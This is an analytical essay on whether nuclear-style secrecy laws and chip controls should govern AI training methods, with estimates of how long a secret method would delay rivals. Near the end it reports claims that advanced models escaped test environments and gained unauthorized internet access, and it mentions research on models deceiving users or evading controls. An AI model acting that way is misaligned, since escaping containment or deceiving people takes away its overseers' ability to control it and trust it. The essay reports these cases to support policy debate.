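John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told a conference in Washington on 30 June 2026 that it was "not misplaced" to call the abilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes the speech as a tacit defense of the administration's hard line on releasing models, which included that month's export controls on Anthropic. Ratcliffe was talking about what finished models can do and about rivals who try to steal them, so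 someone could agree with him and still think that scientists should be free to publish papers on training methods.

### Critics of the analogy

Comparisons like Ratcliffe's are now routine. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the Energy Secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and that a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the original. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the practice is useful to policymakers despite the differences between the technologies.

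The most sustained recent criticism is a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian translation. It argues that people who want to copy nuclear controls give them too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early bomb programs under intense American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programs. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand outside pressure, and got it.

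The essay is about treaties and inspections, but the history it recounts is also a problem for defenders of secrecy. None of the countries that gave up on nuclear weapons did so because they could not find out how a bomb works. If the main nuclear controls deserve less credit than they usually get for the small number of nuclear states, secrecy probably deserves even less.

In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A secrecy law would be domestic, so the general criticism of nuclear treaties does not rule it out. Whether it would work depends on what it covers and how long its secrets would last.

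### Can anyone define the dangerous part?

The Atomic Energy Act names three related subjects that few people outside the power industry need to know much about, whereas people can apply AI to almost any kind of work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison is flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology.

The twelve-person company's method illustrates the difficulty. The same skill at finding flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and programmers fix them. The method might also improve models that write ordinary software or check mathematical proofs. Officials faced this problem with the gas centrifuge and solved it by shutting private companies out, which they could do because only a few companies wanted to build centrifuges.

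Defenders can reply that the law need not name a subject. It could cover only methods that give a model a specific dangerous ability that tests have shown published methods do not provide. An official could apply that rule to the company's method, and the rule would not restrict most research. But nobody would know that the method was secret until someone had run the tests. The rule would therefore extend ordinary classification to private work, which is a large change by itself, without the automatic secrecy that makes Restricted Data unusual.

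### Andreessen's story about classified mathematics

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, says that Biden administration officials once threatened something far broader. He said this in July 2024 on a podcast where he and his partner Ben Horowitz explained why they supported Donald Trump. According to Fortune (2024), the two men had warned officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, might mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics.

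The officials' reply, which Andreessen called "verbatim", was supposedly that the government had "classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", that the research had "vanished", and that the officials would do the same to any area of mathematics that seemed to be "leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he couldn't tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

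Andreessen discussed the meetings again that December with the journalist Bari Weiss. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024 and reports that he called the staff young and "radicalized". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the July podcast's list of people the investors had met at the White House. The list includes Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but doesn't connect either man to the remark.

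TechCrunch also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings, but this was a disagreement from another executive, not a denial by the officials. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered "True" to a video of Andreessen's complaints in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group's site. Sacks did not work for the Biden administration, so his agreement adds little evidence. The quotation depends on Andreessen's memory of a private meeting, and he first told the story while urging people to vote against the administration he was describing. Someone may well have said something like it, but the exact words, and how seriously the speaker meant them, are uncertain.

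The history in the quotation is wrong, because nuclear physics did not vanish. The secret parts continued in government laboratories, and much of the reactor work was public by 1955. The officials who made the threat also had no power to carry it out, since classifying private research on AI would take an act of Congress. Even such an act could not hide linear algebra, which undergraduates learn all over the world. A threat like this could still frighten a company that needed the government's goodwill, as the events of June 2026 suggested.

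### Chips and enriched uranium

A country with a perfect bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, so secrecy was never the only barrier to building a bomb. Advanced computer chips could be a similar barrier for AI, because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and come from few factories. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed an arrangement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with adequate rules of their own could have powerful chips.

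The comparison fails once a model has been trained. A country needs more uranium or plutonium for every bomb it builds, but a developer needs its full stock of chips only to make the first copy of a model. Someone who obtains the model's weights can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian report on the essay, points out that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, while officials can track and count nuclear material.

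The number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of performance also keeps falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halve the necessary computing power about every eight months. If that trend continued for three years, a developer could match today's performance with about 4 percent of the computing power. Better bomb designs also reduce the plutonium needed, but by far less than 96 percent.

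This is also the best reason to combine the two controls. Every improved method that becomes public makes a limit on chips easier to get around, so keeping some methods secret would make the limit last longer. The limit would also help protect a secret method, because a rival without it could not simply compensate by buying more computing power. Neither control would do much to restrict a model whose weights are already public.

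### How long would a secret method last?

The same eight-month figure gives a rough estimate of how long secrecy could delay rivals. Suppose officials classify the twelve-person company's method, which halves the computing power needed to train a model with a certain ability. Rivals who never learn the method, but who improve their other methods at the historical rate, will achieve the same saving in eight months.

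For other methods, the delay in months is eight times the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the method reduces the computing requirement. A method that cuts the requirement to a quarter halves it twice, so the delay is sixteen months.

| Saving in computing power | Time rivals need to match it by other means |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.6 months |
| 50 percent | 8 months |
| 75 percent | 16 months |
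| 90 percent | 27 months |

These figures assume that rivals start level with the company, use the same number of chips, and neither steal the method nor discover it themselves. A rival that starts six months behind will need fourteen months to catch up in the example, but only eight of those months are due to the law. A rival that can double its supply of chips cancels the whole advantage at once. If AI systems begin to do much of the research and the rate of improvement doubles, the eight months shrink to four.

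A broad law could produce a longer delay than the table shows. The historical rate comes from a period when researchers published many of their best ideas, and rivals who could no longer read American papers would probably progress more slowly. If their rate fell by half, the same method would hold them back for sixteen months. But a law broad enough to have that effect would also stop American researchers from reading one another's papers.

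Theft and independent discovery count against the approach. Physicists in three countries worked out the chain reaction almost simultaneously in 1939, and many more people work on AI now than worked on nuclear physics then. Fist and colleagues think that most or all leading companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical trends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight. They add that a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to make it, so a company could give away a classified technique by publishing a model.

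A few months to a year of exclusive use seems a reasonable guess for a method that halves the cost of training. A full year would require good security and rivals who were short of chips. Some insights might last longer, particularly ones that look unpromising until someone has spent a lot of money testing them. But a few months to a year is far less than the years a country might have spent looking for the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

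When the delay is a matter of months, the speed of the bureaucracy matters. The Department of Energy allows itself 90 days to decide on a new nuclear result, and an AI office that took as long would use up more than a third of the eight months. If the company could talk about its method in the meantime, the decision might come too late to matter. Automatic secrecy avoids that problem, and this is the strongest practical argument for a born secret rule in AI. But every researcher with a new training method would then have to wait for permission, including the great majority whose methods were harmless.

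How useful eight months would be also depends on the danger. It is long enough to repair a good deal of software, and it might help a government keep a lead over a rival while they negotiate. It would help little against a permanent risk, such as a method that makes diseases easier to design, unless somebody used the time to prepare vaccines or better screening.

### Who owns the knowledge?

An October 2026 opinion article in *Mint* calls AI and the Manhattan Project "polar opposites" because the government started and ran the atomic project. The *Foreign Affairs* essay makes a similar point and adds that AI companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can write rules.

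Ownership matters because the atomic secrecy system grew out of an employer's power over its staff. The Army could search its workers, restrict what they knew and choose where they lived. The people who understand AI work for companies and universities, change jobs often, and include many foreigners. The export controls of June 2026 applied even to some of Anthropic's staff. A law that required a clearance to work on training methods could push foreign researchers out of American laboratories, and they could take their knowledge to laboratories elsewhere.

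The leading companies might not object to secrecy itself. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed measurements in 2022 of how computing power, data and design affect a model's abilities, but they call current disclosure minimal. A secrecy law would often require the largest companies to withhold what they already withhold for profit. The owners of SILEX also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

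The law would burden everyone else more. University scientists need to publish to advance their careers. The twelve-person company may have planned its conference talk to attract customers or investors, and the Atomic Energy Act offers no compensation for losing that opportunity. An engineer who moves between AI companies already risks a lawsuit over trade secrets, and under a secrecy law she might risk prison. That would suit large employers, but their convenience is not a good reason to pass the law.

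### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has compared himself to Leo Szilard, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Szilard came to think that secrecy among scientists had delayed the American bomb, and secrecy could similarly delay work on making AI safe. Researchers who study why models deceive their users or evade controls need to know how companies train them. Keeping a training method secret hides how to build a better model, but it also hides the likely cause of a fault.

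For this reason, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about AI research, including how models are improving, how much research the companies have handed over to AI systems, and what has gone wrong. They think this would help scientists work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They would exempt some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies have nothing comparable, and would have companies give certain sensitive information only to the government. They also oppose any legal duty to publish the science itself.

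Their exception is close to the part of a secrecy law that makes sense, since it covers a few recent results that rivals lack and leaves general knowledge in the open. A born secret rule would instead keep everything closed until an official had time to open it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued for shared norms rather than locking down AI development, and wanted even rivals to exchange safety technology. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, American scientists could not give a foreign laboratory a classified safety method without a formal agreement between governments.

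Congress could require independent examination of companies' secret methods without making the research secret from everyone else. Defenders of classification might argue that it could bring in more examiners, since outsiders see very little now. Cleared scientists from a government laboratory could study methods that no journalist or professor can study today, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's tests of Claude show that this kind of examination is possible. The FRONTIER Act would inform the government without classifying the research. Developers would send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government would learn what it needed, and independent researchers could still publish their findings.

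The voluntary testing program of 2026 shows on a small scale what secret oversight would be like. Its tests are unpublished, so independent researchers cannot judge whether they are any good. If Congress classified both the research and the tests, outsiders would lose most of their remaining ways to check them.

### Who would hold the power?

An American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Gibbons compares this power to that of Altman and Amodei, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The comparison is loose because the harm would come later and through other people's misuse, but she thinks the nuclear analogy helps when it draws attention to this concentration of power. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

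A secrecy law would shift some of the companies' power to officials. That could be an improvement, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. But the officials would decide in private, about matters that reporters could not legally describe. The nuclear precedent is poor, since the Atomic Energy Commission hid experiments on people and controlled what KMS could disclose while its own laboratories competed with the company.

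Secrecy could also strengthen the largest companies, because they can afford guarded buildings, cleared staff and lawyers who know the officials, and the twelve-person company can't. Andreessen said that President Biden's order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries. He had money at stake in smaller companies, but Techdirt says some critics also expect the Trump administration's testing program to favor larger companies. Fist and colleagues support preparing to slow AI research if it becomes too dangerous, but they reject any regulation that seems likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

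Supporters of secrecy can point out that spreading power has dangers too. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if every company could build a hydrogen bomb. If a model could help its users kill on that scale, letting a few accountable people control it would be the lesser evil. This is a strong argument for restricting access to such a model, but a weaker one for restricting research, because a paper on cheaper training also helps new companies compete with the ones that already hold the power.

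### Which tool suits which danger?

Governments and companies have at least four alternatives to classification, and each controls something different.

| Tool | What it controls best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company security | Weights and unpublished methods | Companies decide how much to spend, and staff may talk |
| Staged access | Abilities that help defenders as well as attackers | Useless once the weights are public |
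| Export control | Sales of chips and transfers of weights abroad | Does not stop misuse by Americans |
| Control of chips | Training of the largest models | Weakens as methods improve, and does not stop copying |
| Classification | Details of weapons and of the government's own tests | Slow, and hard to confine to the dangerous part |

Staged access suits cyber abilities best. A developer gives a new model first to the companies that maintain important software, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Unlike classification, this lets selected companies use the ability while keeping it from most people. Someone still has to choose which companies get access first. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed a plan to widen access to Anthropic's Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Each added company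 protects more software but is also another place from which the model could leak.

Dangerous biological capabilities need a different mix of controls, because defenders cannot fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Keeping a model's weights private lets the developer filter answers and watch for misuse. Restricting the small amount of new biological data that would most help someone make a virus more dangerous could prevent some models from acquiring the capability at all. Classifying AI methods would not address the danger, which lies in facts about diseases rather than in how a company trained the model.

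For nuclear weapons, the existing Act already covers the secret information, and the government can help companies recognize it without creating a new category.

These secrecy measures would do little to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. These companies already had the secrets. They needed better containment and testing, and other companies needed to know what had gone wrong.

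That leaves unpublished training methods, where the nuclear model fits best. Company security should come first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, and think leading developers can probably begin now on the first three, which include checks on staff and suppliers. The top two would add shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel. A company need not guard everything equally. If it thought thieves mostly wanted its model weights, it might protect those at the fourth level and its methods at the second.

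Chip controls would then lengthen any lead that security measures preserved. Export controls could stop a company from sending a finished model to a hostile government, but they are a clumsy way to regulate customers who only send the model questions.

Classifying a private method makes sense only in rare cases, such as when a result would plainly help someone cause mass casualties, rivals don't have it, and its discoverer insists on publishing it. Even then, the secrecy should expire quickly. The one-year term of a patent secrecy order roughly matches how long a valuable AI method might stay exclusive. Under the Restricted Data rule, a training method from 2026 could stay classified long after every competitor had found something better.
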